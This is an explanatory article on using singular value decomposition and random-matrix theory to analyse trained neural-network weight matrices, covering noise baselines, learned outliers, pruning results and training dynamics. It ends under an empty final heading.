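# Singular value and spectral analysis of trained weight matrices

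## What does a singular value decomposition show about a weight matrix?

A neural network learns from examples and stores most of what it learns in its weight matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies the vector it receives. A large language model contains hundreds of these tables, often with millions of entries each, and a single entry means little on its own. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method of linear algebra, splits any matrix into simple pieces and ranks them by size. Researchers use it to look for mechanisms inside trained networks, to separate what training has added from the random numbers it started with, and to find parts that a network can do without. SVD also takes little compute because, as *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, spectral measurements can be made directly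 from the saved weights, without running data through the model or training it further.

### Gains and directions

A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns an input vector x of length n into an output vector Wx of length m. The SVD writes W as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is an input direction (a right singular vector) and each u is an output direction (a left singular vector). The v's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. Each σ is a singular value, a nonnegative gain, and by convention the largest comes first. The full list of singular values is the spectrum of the matrix, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank.

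For an input x, each term measures how much of v is in x, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the output along u. A term can therefore be read as an instruction to detect v and write u with strength σ. The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares the terms to neurons, which also pair an input direction with an output direction. The SVD, however, is entirely linear, and its input directions are all at right angles to each other, as are its output directions. Neurons apply a nonlinear function, and their directions cannot all be at right angles because a transformer layer usually has four times as many neurons as input dimensions.

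Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Multiplying its transpose by the matrix itself gives a symmetric matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). That matrix stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 45 and the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 5, without turning either. The singular values are the square roots of these factors, 6.71 and 2.24, and the input directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2 to give it length one. The output directions follow by applying the original matrix: (1, 1) goes to (3, 9), which points along (1, 3), and (1, −1) goes to (3, −1). Written out as matrices, the two terms are

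- rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), with gain 6.71;
- rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with gain 2.24.

The two terms add up to the original matrix. The squares of the matrix's four entries sum to 50, and so do the two squared singular values, 45 and 5. For any matrix, the sum of the squared entries, called the squared Frobenius norm, equals the sum of the squared singular values. The first term here accounts for 90% of this sum.

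In a more geometric derivation of the same result, v₁ is the unit vector that W stretches the most, v₂ is the unit vector it stretches the most among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The outputs are then perpendicular too. If Wv₁ and Wv₂ were not, tilting v₁ slightly toward or away from v₂ would produce a longer output, so v₁ would not be the vector that W stretches the most.

Flipping the signs of a term's singular vectors u and v together leaves the term unchanged. It maps input along v to output along u, and input along −v to output along −u, so neither choice of sign is the "real" one. Where two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate their directions into each other, which limits what can be concluded from either direction alone.

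### The best approximation, and of what

The Eckart-Young theorem states that no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W than the matrix formed by the first k terms of the sum. This holds for both the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the difference between W and the approximation.

In the spectral norm, no matrix B of rank k approximates W better than the truncated sum does. The first k + 1 input directions of W span a space of k + 1 dimensions, and because B has rank k, it sends some unit vector in that space to zero. W − B acts on that vector exactly as W does, and W maps every unit vector in the space to a vector of length at least σₖ₊₁. The error of B is therefore at least σₖ₊₁, which is the error of the truncated sum. In the example, the best matrix of rank one is the first term, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and its error is 2.24.

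The theorem concerns only the matrix, not the network around it. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes the error in the weights, which truncation minimizes, from the error in the layer's output on the inputs it actually receives, which is what matters in operation. If the inputs to the example matrix are typically ten times as large along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), the first term contributes 45 units of squared output for every 500 from the second. Dropping the second term then removes 10% of the squared norm of the matrix but 92% of the squared output. Later layers can widen or close this gap, since they may be insensitive to a large change in one direction and sensitive to a small change in another.

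*Small Singular Values Matter* (2025), an analysis of pretrained transformers, found signs of learning among the largest singular values, as expected, but also among the smallest. The corresponding singular vectors overlapped considerably with the directions along which the layer's inputs vary. A small singular value is therefore weak evidence that its term in the decomposition has little effect.

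### The matrices of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Every part of the model reads from this vector and adds its result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). OpenAI's GPT-2 medium, which is often used in this research because it is small and public, has a residual stream of 1024 dimensions and 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP.

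An attention head moves information from one token position to another using four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues showed that these matrices act only in pairs. The head uses the QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, to score how strongly one token should attend to another. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from the attended token and where in the residual stream it writes the copy. These products are the natural objects to decompose, although multiplying them out to run the model would waste a lot of computation.

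The MLP's input matrix reads from the residual stream into 4096 neurons, and its output matrix writes from the neurons back to the stream. The unembedding comes last and turns the final residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Hugging Face lists GPT-2's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens.

| Matrix in GPT-2 medium | Shape (rows × columns) | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| QK matrix, one per head | 1024 × 1024 | 64 |
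| OV matrix, one per head | 1024 × 1024 | 64 |
| MLP input matrix, one per layer | 4096 × 1024 | 1024 |
| MLP output matrix, one per layer | 1024 × 4096 | 1024 |
| Unembedding | 50,257 × 1024 | 1024 |

The head matrices have low rank because each layer divides its 1024 dimensions among 16 heads, leaving 64 for each. The value matrix W_V has 64 rows, so it reduces any residual-stream vector to 64 numbers, and W_O's output is a linear combination of its 64 columns. Their product has over a million entries but at most 64 nonzero singular values; the other 960 are exactly zero. The same holds for the QK matrix, whose query and key factors both pass through 64 dimensions. A sharp drop after a head matrix's 64th singular value therefore comes from the architecture and is not evidence about training.

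The description "detect this, write that" fits the OV matrix directly, since both directions in each term lie in the residual stream. A QK matrix computes a score for a pair of tokens and writes nothing to the residual stream. Each of its terms detects one direction in the attending token and another in the attended token, and raises the score when both are present with matching signs. The MLP input matrix fits the description on the input side, but its output directions are patterns across neurons, and the nonlinear function then applied to each neuron separately does not preserve them. Because of this nonlinearity, one cannot multiply the MLP's two matrices together and decompose the product, as one can with the matrices of an attention head.

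Most layers add a constant vector, the bias, which a weight matrix alone cannot express. *Beyond Components* (2025) appends a dimension that always equals one to the input and stores the bias as an extra part of the matrix, so that the SVD applies in the same way to attention and MLP weights. Transformers also normalize the residual stream before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues note that everything in this step except a division by the vector's overall spread is a fixed transformation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Folding changes the matrix and therefore its singular values and vectors, so two studies of the same model may decompose slightly different matrices.

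One advantage of the SVD is that it does not rely on the residual stream's individual coordinates, which have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get a model that behaves identically. Reading a matrix coordinate by coordinate would then give a different answer, but the singular values would not change, and the singular vectors would rotate with the space.

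### How many directions carry the weight

Rank is a blunt measure, because it counts a singular value of 0.001 the same as one of 100. Effective rank is a smoother count of the directions that carry most of a matrix's weight. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one, and then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

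effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the ordinary rank when all nonzero singular values are equal. The example matrix has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its effective rank is 1.75. Roy and Vetterli work through a 4 × 4 matrix that describes correlated signals. By their formula, its effective rank is 4 when the correlation is zero, 3.08 at 0.5 and 1.49 at 0.9, while its ordinary rank stays at 4.

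Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant does not change its effective rank, which is why *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* pairs effective rank with the Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's scale but not the shape of its spectrum. Computing the shares from squared singular values instead would give the example matrix an effective rank of 1.38, so effective ranks are comparable only when they are computed with the same formula.

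A common alternative is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared singular value. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) argue against it because one dominant singular value can keep it near one while many other directions are active. For example, a matrix with 99 singular values of 5 and one of 100 has a stable rank of 1.25 and an effective rank of about 72. In a language model they trained, cutting each matrix to its effective rank preserved quality, and cutting further reduced it sharply. Their training included a penalty that pushes small singular values toward zero, so the threshold may be less sharp in models trained without it. Xu compressed models of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families by four methods and found that stable rank was the better predictor of the damage for all four. The results are compatible because the first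 concerns where to cut a single matrix and the second concerns how much compression will damage a whole model.

### Features and superposition

Finding a direction in a weight matrix is of interest only if the model uses directions to represent things. In most of this literature, a feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents something the model uses, such as the gender of a noun or the fact that the text is in French. Evidence for such directions goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems used to represent words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit firmly to any of them, so the term remains somewhat loose.

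"Toy Models of Superposition" mainly studied how many features fit into a given space, by training small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features, two dimensions, and all features active most of the time, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, no longer at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that are not quite orthogonal, is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because each active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. A nonlinear function at the output can filter out much of this noise, and a purely linear version of the same network never used superposition. The paper notes that it is unclear how far such results carry over to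 real networks.

The SVD of an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium gives at most 1024 input directions, all at right angles, so if the model uses more features than that, some of them cannot have a singular vector of their own. The SVD can also fail to recover a small number of features if they overlap. Suppose the rows of the example matrix, (3, 0) and (4, 5), are two features that a layer detects. They lie about 51 degrees apart. The SVD returns (1, 1), which is 6 degrees from the stronger feature, (4, 5), and (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the weaker one, (3, 0), so only the stronger feature is recognizable in the result.

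### Directions or shape

Research on trained weights uses the decomposition in two ways. One is to interpret the singular vectors individually, by working out what each detects or writes. For example, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) treats the SVD terms of MLP matrices in the GPT-2 family as "detector-effector units" and measures how much each contributes to the model's predictions. Unlike the more common methods, it does not train a second network to interpret the first. This approach works only to the extent that singular vectors match features.

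The other approach is to examine the shape of the spectrum: how fast the singular values fall off, whether a few stand apart, and how heavy the tail is. This doesn't require any single direction to be meaningful, so superposition is less of a problem. It does require a baseline, because a matrix of random numbers also has large and small singular values, in proportions that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts. *Small Singular Values Matter* uses such a baseline, treating agreement with random-matrix theory as a sign of randomness and departures from it as a sign of learning.

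## How can learned structure be told from random noise in a spectrum?

To see what training has added to a weight matrix, a researcher needs to know the spectrum of its random initial weights. For large matrices, a law from random-matrix theory that Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967 gives this spectrum almost exactly.

### The spectrum of pure noise

Let a matrix have m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. As the matrix grows, the distribution of its singular values approaches a fixed curve with two sharp edges:

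p(σ) = √[(σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)] / (π m s² σ), for σ between σ₋ and σ₊

σ₊ = s(√n + √m) and σ₋ = s(√n − √m)

The entries do not have to be Gaussian. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) initialized their networks with uniformly distributed weights and noted that Gaussian weights have the same singular value distribution.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has MLP output matrices of 768 rows and 3072 columns. If the entries are random with standard deviation 0.02, a common starting value, the edges of the spectrum are 0.02 × (55.4 − 27.7) = 0.55 and 0.02 × (55.4 + 27.7) = 1.66. An untrained matrix of this shape therefore amplifies some directions three times as much as others and has no singular value near zero. For a square matrix with 768 rows and entries of the same standard deviation, the spectrum runs from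 0 to 1.11.

Researchers usually treat the singular values between the edges (the bulk) as noise and those outside (the outliers) as signs of learning. It is safer to treat the outliers as learned than to treat the bulk as noise.

### Signals that leave no outlier

Suppose that training adds one rank-one term θuvᵀ to the random matrix, so that an input along v now produces an extra output along u with strength θ. An outlier appears only if θ is large enough. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found a transition of this kind in covariance matrices, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi worked it out for the singular values of rectangular matrices. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025), which applies the theory to models fine-tuned with deliberately added noise, gives the condition as

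θ > s(mn)^¼

For the 768 × 3072 matrix the threshold is 0.02 × 39.2 = 0.78. Below it, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, and in the limit of large matrices the singular vectors carry no information about u or v. Above it, an outlier appears at √[(θ² + s²m)(θ² + s²n)] / θ. This is always larger than θ, because the noise inflates it. The limiting formulas give these values for the example:

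| Planted gain θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with u (output) | Squared cosine with v (input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.66 (edge of the bulk) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A planted gain of 1 would lie well inside the bulk on its own, but combined with the noise it produces a singular value just outside. That outlier's singular vectors are a poor guide to what training added, since most of the input vector is noise. Singular vectors are therefore safest to interpret when their singular values lie far outside the bulk.

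A term below the threshold can still matter to the network. With θ at 0.7, no singular value stands out from the bulk. Yet anyone who already knew u and v could compute uᵀWv and get 0.7, give or take 0.02, because the noise along one fixed pair of directions is no larger than the noise in a single entry. The planted term is 35 times as large as that noise. The SVD misses it because the top singular value is the maximum over all pairs of directions, and noise alone reaches 1.66 along some pair. A spectrum without outliers therefore does not prove that a matrix has learned nothing, and knowing which directions the data use can reveal structure that is not visible in the weights alone.

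Thamm and colleagues point to a more extreme case, in which a student network learns to imitate a network with random weights. If the student imitates it perfectly, its own weights will look random too, even though all of them were learned.

### Spacings and vector entries

The Marchenko-Pastur curve depends on the variance and independence of the matrix entries, so a moderate misfit is hard to interpret. Thamm and colleagues therefore used finer statistics, which have the same form for a very wide class of random matrices.

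They began with the gaps between neighbouring singular values. Singular values lie closer together in some parts of a spectrum than in others, so the researchers first stretched the scale until the average gap was one everywhere, a step known as unfolding. For a random matrix, a gap of size d then has the probability density

P(d) = (πd/2) exp(−πd²/4)

This formula, the Wigner surmise, approaches zero as the gap shrinks because the singular values of a random matrix repel each other. If points were scattered independently along a line, small gaps would be the most common.

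Thamm and colleagues ran the test on 22 weight matrices from eight trained image classifiers, ranging from small networks to the large networks AlexNet and VGG19. They could not reject the Wigner surmise at the 5% level for any of the matrices, and the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. In one small network, they also counted how many singular values fell into windows of increasing length. The variance of this count grew only with the logarithm of the length, as it does for a random matrix, rather than in proportion to the length, as it would if the values were independent.

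A different test uses the singular vectors. The entries of a random unit vector with m components look like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter-Thomas distribution. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, most of the singular vectors fit this distribution, and only those with the largest singular values did not. Thamm and colleagues concluded that the bulk remains random after training and that the learned information is in a few large singular values and their vectors. They also found that the tail of large values did not follow a power law in most of their networks, which matters for the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization.

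The same tests distinguished between kinds of training. Some networks fit their data while their weights barely move, which researchers call lazy learning. The spectra of these networks matched random-matrix theory throughout, but the spectra of networks whose weights had moved far did not. The most accurate networks were between these extremes.

A matrix can pass these tests and still contain learned structure, so passing is limited evidence of randomness. Many kinds of random matrix share the same gap statistics, and a matrix can change considerably without affecting them. For example, multiplying a random matrix by a fixed matrix that stretches some directions moderately more than others changes the histogram but not the distribution of the gaps. The entry test detects vectors concentrated on particular coordinates. This makes sense for hidden neurons but not for a transformer's residual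 stream, where a learned direction spread evenly over all coordinates would pass as noise.

### Departures at both ends in transformers

The same three researchers later studied language models and found more complicated results than they had for image classifiers. *Small Singular Values Matter* examines BERT, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the 410-million-parameter version of EleutherAI's Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training.

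In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention output matrices, whose spectra stayed close to the Marchenko-Pastur law. In Pythia, block 20 had many more large singular values than block 2, perhaps because blocks near the input receive weaker training signals.

To check that outliers reflect learning, the researchers compared the weights with the data. They ran text through each model, recorded the inputs to a layer, and computed the activation covariance, whose eigenvectors are the independent directions along which those inputs vary. For each right singular vector v of the layer's weight matrix, they took the largest dot product between v and any eigenvector. A value of 1 would mean that v matches an eigenvector exactly. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, the value would be about 0.12.

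BERT's MLP input matrix in block 10 had outliers at both ends of its spectrum. The corresponding vectors scored above 0.5 at both ends, and scores fell considerably in between. In the same block of the two other models, outliers and high overlap again went together:

| Matrix (block 10) | Pythia | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Large end | Large end |
| Key and value | Large end | Both ends |
| Attention output | Neither end | Neither end |
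| MLP input | Both ends | Both ends |
| MLP output | Both ends | Little overlap |

Llama has an additional MLP matrix, the gate, which behaved like its MLP input matrix. The models' key and value matrices differ because of their shapes. Pythia's are square, so the noise spectrum reaches down to zero and nothing can lie below it. Llama's are not square, which leaves a gap between zero and the spectrum's lower edge where small outliers can appear.

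The pattern varied with depth. In Pythia's block 15, the attention output matrix did show overlap among its largest singular values, while the MLP output matrix showed none among its smallest. A matrix type that looks untrained in one block may therefore have learned structure in another.

Pythia's checkpoints show when the overlap arises. There was none at the start, because the weights and activations were both random. After 1000 training steps, the vectors with large singular values had begun to align with the data in every type of matrix. Over the rest of the 143,000 steps, this alignment grew in the query, key and value matrices and faded in the attention output matrix. The vectors with small singular values aligned with the data only late in training, most strongly in the MLP input matrix.

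A small singular value can be learned. In a non-square matrix, every direction starts with a substantial gain, and training can make a layer less sensitive to a direction as well as more sensitive. For example, training might lower one singular value from 0.6 to 0.2 and raise another from 1.6 to 2. The published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how vectors with small singular values can carry more information than vectors with larger ones.

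### Deleting parts of the spectrum

Overlap with the data shows that a layer is tuned to its inputs, but not that the model depends on this tuning. To test whether it does, the researchers ordered the singular values of each matrix by size and split them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in all of Pythia's matrices of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

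Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller values did steadily less damage. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the MLP input and output matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports in its published version that removing the values that deviate from random-matrix theory raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk.

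The sizes of the deleted pieces cannot explain the MLP result. In a random matrix with the four-to-one shape of Pythia's MLP matrices, the smallest tenth of the singular values accounts for about 3% of the squared Frobenius norm and a middle tenth for about 9%. If only size mattered, deleting the smallest tenth should have done the least damage. In a square random matrix, the smallest tenth accounts for less than 0.1%, so small singular values are much less likely to matter there.

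Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of removing small singular values. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Hsu and colleagues on a BERT model they fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are similar. Removing the smallest tenth of each layer's singular values reduced performance as much as removing the second-largest tenth. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, improved models by removing small singular values without fine-tuning.

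To reconcile these results, *Small Singular Values Matter* varied the order of deletion and fine-tuning. It tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and deleted singular values from all of the model's matrices except the embeddings. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left final accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but deleting them after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest tenth after fine-tuning brought the model close to guessing. The published version ranks the smallest of the ten groups as high as third in influence after fine-tuning.

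This experiment does not show that small singular values become important only through fine-tuning, or that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, as an early version of the paper concluded. Removing the values before fine-tuning gives the model a chance to repair the damage, which removing them afterwards does not. Removing the smallest singular values from Pythia's MLP matrices also made the model worse, with no fine-tuning at all. The experiment's task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, is also a poor measure of alignment.

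The importance of the smallest singular values may also change during fine-tuning, though the evidence is thin. A personal project page, *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, describes similar deletions in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The smallest values were critical early in fine-tuning and mattered less after longer training.

*Compress to Impress* (2025) compared each singular value in selected matrices of GPT-J, an open language model, with its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. Across four tasks, the rank correlations were between 0.006 and 0.035, so a singular value's size barely predicted whether raising it would help or hurt. Because these gradients can be positive or negative, however, the result does not rule out that large singular values affect the loss more, in either direction.

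### Choosing the null model

All of these comparisons depend on what the researcher assumes about the noise, including its variance. Researchers can use the variance at the start of training, estimate it from the trained matrix's entries, or fit it to the bulk of the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues fitted the bulk, setting the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fitting the upper edge and the variance. This method allows for a spectrum that is only partly random, but it cannot detect outliers at the small end because the smallest value defines the lower edge.

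*Small Singular Values Matter* estimated the noise variance from each trained matrix's entries, because training had shrunk some of Llama's matrices considerably. This can produce false outliers. Suppose the 768 × 3072 noise matrix acquires ten learned directions, each with a gain of 10. They roughly double the squared norm, so the estimated standard deviation rises from 0.020 to 0.029 and the predicted edges move to 0.80 and 2.39. About a fifth of the pure noise values now lie below the lower edge and look learned, while real outliers between 1.66 and 2.39 fall inside the predicted bulk. The spectrum alone therefore could not show whether the small outliers were learned. The overlap with the activation covariance is stronger evidence that they were, because it does not depend on the variance estimate and would not appear in noise.

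Weight decay complicates the baseline further. It multiplies all weights by a number slightly below one at every step, so any component that training on the data does not maintain gradually shrinks. The bulk keeps its shape but becomes narrower. Compared with its starting variance, the matrix has changed a great deal, although it may contain no learned structure. The detection threshold falls with the noise. If s falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while training holds a planted gain at 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.39 and an outlier emerges, even though the learned term is no stronger.

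A simulation avoids some of these choices. *addendum basic facts about language models during training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted a Gaussian to the entries of Pythia matrices, drew random matrices of the same shape from it, and compared the singular values. The trained matrices had more values near zero than the random ones. Weight decay, sparse weights or learned suppression could produce this excess, and the histogram is not enough to identify the cause.

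The ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law is the wrong baseline for the OV and QK matrices because each is a product, so its entries are not independent even before training. In an untrained attention head of the size used in GPT-2 medium, with 64 × 1024 factors whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, the entries of the 1024 × 1024 product have a standard deviation of 0.0032. A matrix of independent entries with that standard deviation would have singular values between 0 and 0.20. The product has 64 nonzero singular values between about 0.27 and 0.56, so all of them would look learned against that baseline.

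For a matrix that is a product of learned factors, a random baseline can be made by multiplying random factors of the same shapes and decomposing the product. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post, uses such a baseline for QK matrices and checks it by simulation. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, by Hayase, Collins and Karakida, makes a related point about the full matrix of attention scores between tokens. These scores are not independent, and their spectrum differs from the Marchenko-Pastur law, which earlier work had obtained by treating them as independent random entries. Comparing two heads requires a different baseline, in which their directions are rotated at random.

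### Pruning with the Marchenko-Pastur law

Deleting the bulk of a spectrum and keeping only the outliers can damage a network even when the bulk is noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* shows this with two image classifiers, one of which had its first two layers frozen at their random starting values during training. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. When singular values were removed from the first two layers until 80% of the total was gone, the fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, but the partly frozen one fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the output of those particular random matrices, so it depended on them even though they contained nothing learned.

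Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, ask how much removing a component changes the network's output. If no class score changes by more than δ, every training example whose correct class led by more than 2δ keeps its classification, because the correct score can fall by at most δ and a rival can rise by at most δ. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, the edge of the bulk gives a high-probability bound on this change. They also show that under a weight penalty and certain conditions on training, the random part eventually vanishes while the learned outliers settle at stable values.

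Their experiments used image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Layers can differ greatly, even within the same model. In one matrix of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, 99.73% of the spectrum fitted the bulk almost perfectly, while in another the share was 73% and the fit was poor.

Berlyand and colleagues compared several ways of setting weights in this model to zero, each followed by brief fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest entries. The direct spectral method removes or thins out the part of each matrix below the upper edge of the bulk. A third method, SER, deliberately removes too much and then restores the most useful entries, using the Marchenko-Pastur fit to decide how much can be removed from each layer. A hybrid method uses magnitude pruning at first and switches to SER at higher levels of pruning. The unpruned model scored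 85.11%.

| Accuracy (%) by share of weights removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 85.16 | 84.46 | 81.67 | 67.44 |
| Direct spectral method | 85.14 | 84.55 | 82.57 | 71.53 |
| SER | 84.98 | 84.55 | 83.27 | 77.94 |
| Hybrid | 85.17 | 84.64 | 83.37 | 78.01 |

At low levels of pruning, using the spectrum gives almost no improvement over the much simpler magnitude rule. At 70% pruning, the direct method beats magnitude pruning by about 4 points, and SER beats the direct method by more than 6. Berlyand and colleagues consider the direct method too coarse for modern vision transformers and do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. The comparison doesn't show how much of SER's advantage comes from the Marchenko-Pastur fit, because it has no version that restores entries under layer budgets chosen another way.

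Larger networks tended to lose less accuracy. With half the weights removed by the hybrid method, the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, another vision transformer, lost 4.5, 2.6 and 1.7 points. Berlyand and colleagues suggest that large matrices follow the asymptotic law more closely and may contain more removable noise. But larger networks may be easier to prune by any method. ResNet18, a small convolutional network, lost only 0.6 points, so size alone does not determine the loss across different designs.

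## How do singular values change during training?

A randomly initialized weight matrix has a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, which changes during training. For most networks, nobody can calculate how the spectrum changes, but it is possible for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. These networks can compute only what a single matrix could, but their weights go through plateaus and sudden jumps during training, as those of nonlinear networks do.

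### The solvable case

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two weight matrices, W₂W₁x, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. They assumed uncorrelated inputs that vary equally in all directions. The correlation matrix between inputs and desired outputs then contains everything the network can learn, and its SVD splits the task into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s. If the singular vectors of both layers start out lined up with these modes, the modes do not interact. Let a and b be the gains of the two layers along one mode. When they are equal, the network's total gain u = ab obeys

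τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor s − u is the error that remains. The factor u is there because the training signal for each layer passes through the other layer, so two weak layers give each other weak signals. Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the error runs out, which makes an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / [exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀]

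Take two modes with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at u₀ = 0.001, with τ = 1:

| Time | Gain of strong mode | Gain of weak mode | Effective rank of W₂W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 1.65 |

The strong mode reaches half its final gain at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. The strong mode has almost finished growing before the weak one visibly starts. Effective rank falls sharply and then partly recovers, so a falling effective rank can mean that a network has learned its strongest modes but not yet the others. Each of the two matrices has gain √u along a mode, so their own singular values end at 2 and 1.

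The ordering comes from depth. In a network with one weight matrix, each mode follows τ dw/dt = s − w, and at any given time all modes have completed the same fraction of their growth.

In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula closely, even though their modes competed. A network with a tanh nonlinearity roughly followed it on the same task. Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depended on the problem.

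### The first steps away from noise

Practical networks start with a broad random bulk of singular values, rather than with all of them near zero. Gradient descent then adds structure to this bulk. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per training example, each the outer product of the error signal at the layer's output and the layer's input. In a two-layer network with a single output, the error signals at the hidden layer all point roughly along the output weights, so the sum is also roughly rank one. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that the first gradient step is close to a rank-one matrix whose input direction is the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels. With a large enough learning rate, this matrix adds a singular value that lies outside the bulk.

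Larger steps also change what the hidden layer computes. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) examines the matrix of hidden activations when the step size grows as nᵅ, where n is the problem size. For α below 1/4, the matrix gains one outlier, which follows a linear function of the input. For α between 1/4 and 1/3, it gains a second, which follows the square of that function.

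*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) extended the calculation to many training steps. Every gradient depends on the random starting weights, which violates the classical outlier threshold's assumption that the added term is independent of the noise. The paper's theory accounts for this dependence and predicts when each outlier leaves the bulk. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the bulk stayed in place and the outliers moved almost identically in networks of width 256 and 2048.

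In tasks with many outputs, such as language modelling and ImageNet classification, training reshaped the whole bulk rather than leaving it fixed and adding a few outliers. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so its error signals point in many directions and their sum is not close to low rank. This is another reason not to treat the bulk of a language model's weight matrix as untouched noise.

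### Effective rank in practical networks

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracked singular values through training in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a transformer language model. The largest singular values grew disproportionately, and effective rank fell in nearly every matrix. The leading singular vectors settled into their final directions earlier than the rest.

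Yunis and colleagues tested which part of the spectrum the networks relied on by deleting half of the singular values from every matrix except the last. When they kept the larger half, the loss stayed close to the full model's throughout training. This test is coarser than the one in *Small Singular Values Matter*, which deleted the values by tenths, and it cannot show whether the very smallest values matter more than those in the middle.

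These trends resemble those in the linear theory, but the mechanism may differ. In that theory, the output directions of each layer match the input directions of the next. In the four practical networks, this alignment was absent at the start, and only a weak signal of it developed among the leading directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis with an updated version of the study, reports that this signal develops and then disappears, and concludes that existing theory does not capture the training of such networks.

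A small MLP could fit either the true CIFAR-10 labels or random ones perfectly, but its middle layers had a much higher effective rank when it memorized the random labels. A few directions can express what images of the same class have in common, whereas random labels require the network to treat each image separately.

### Random motion and repulsion

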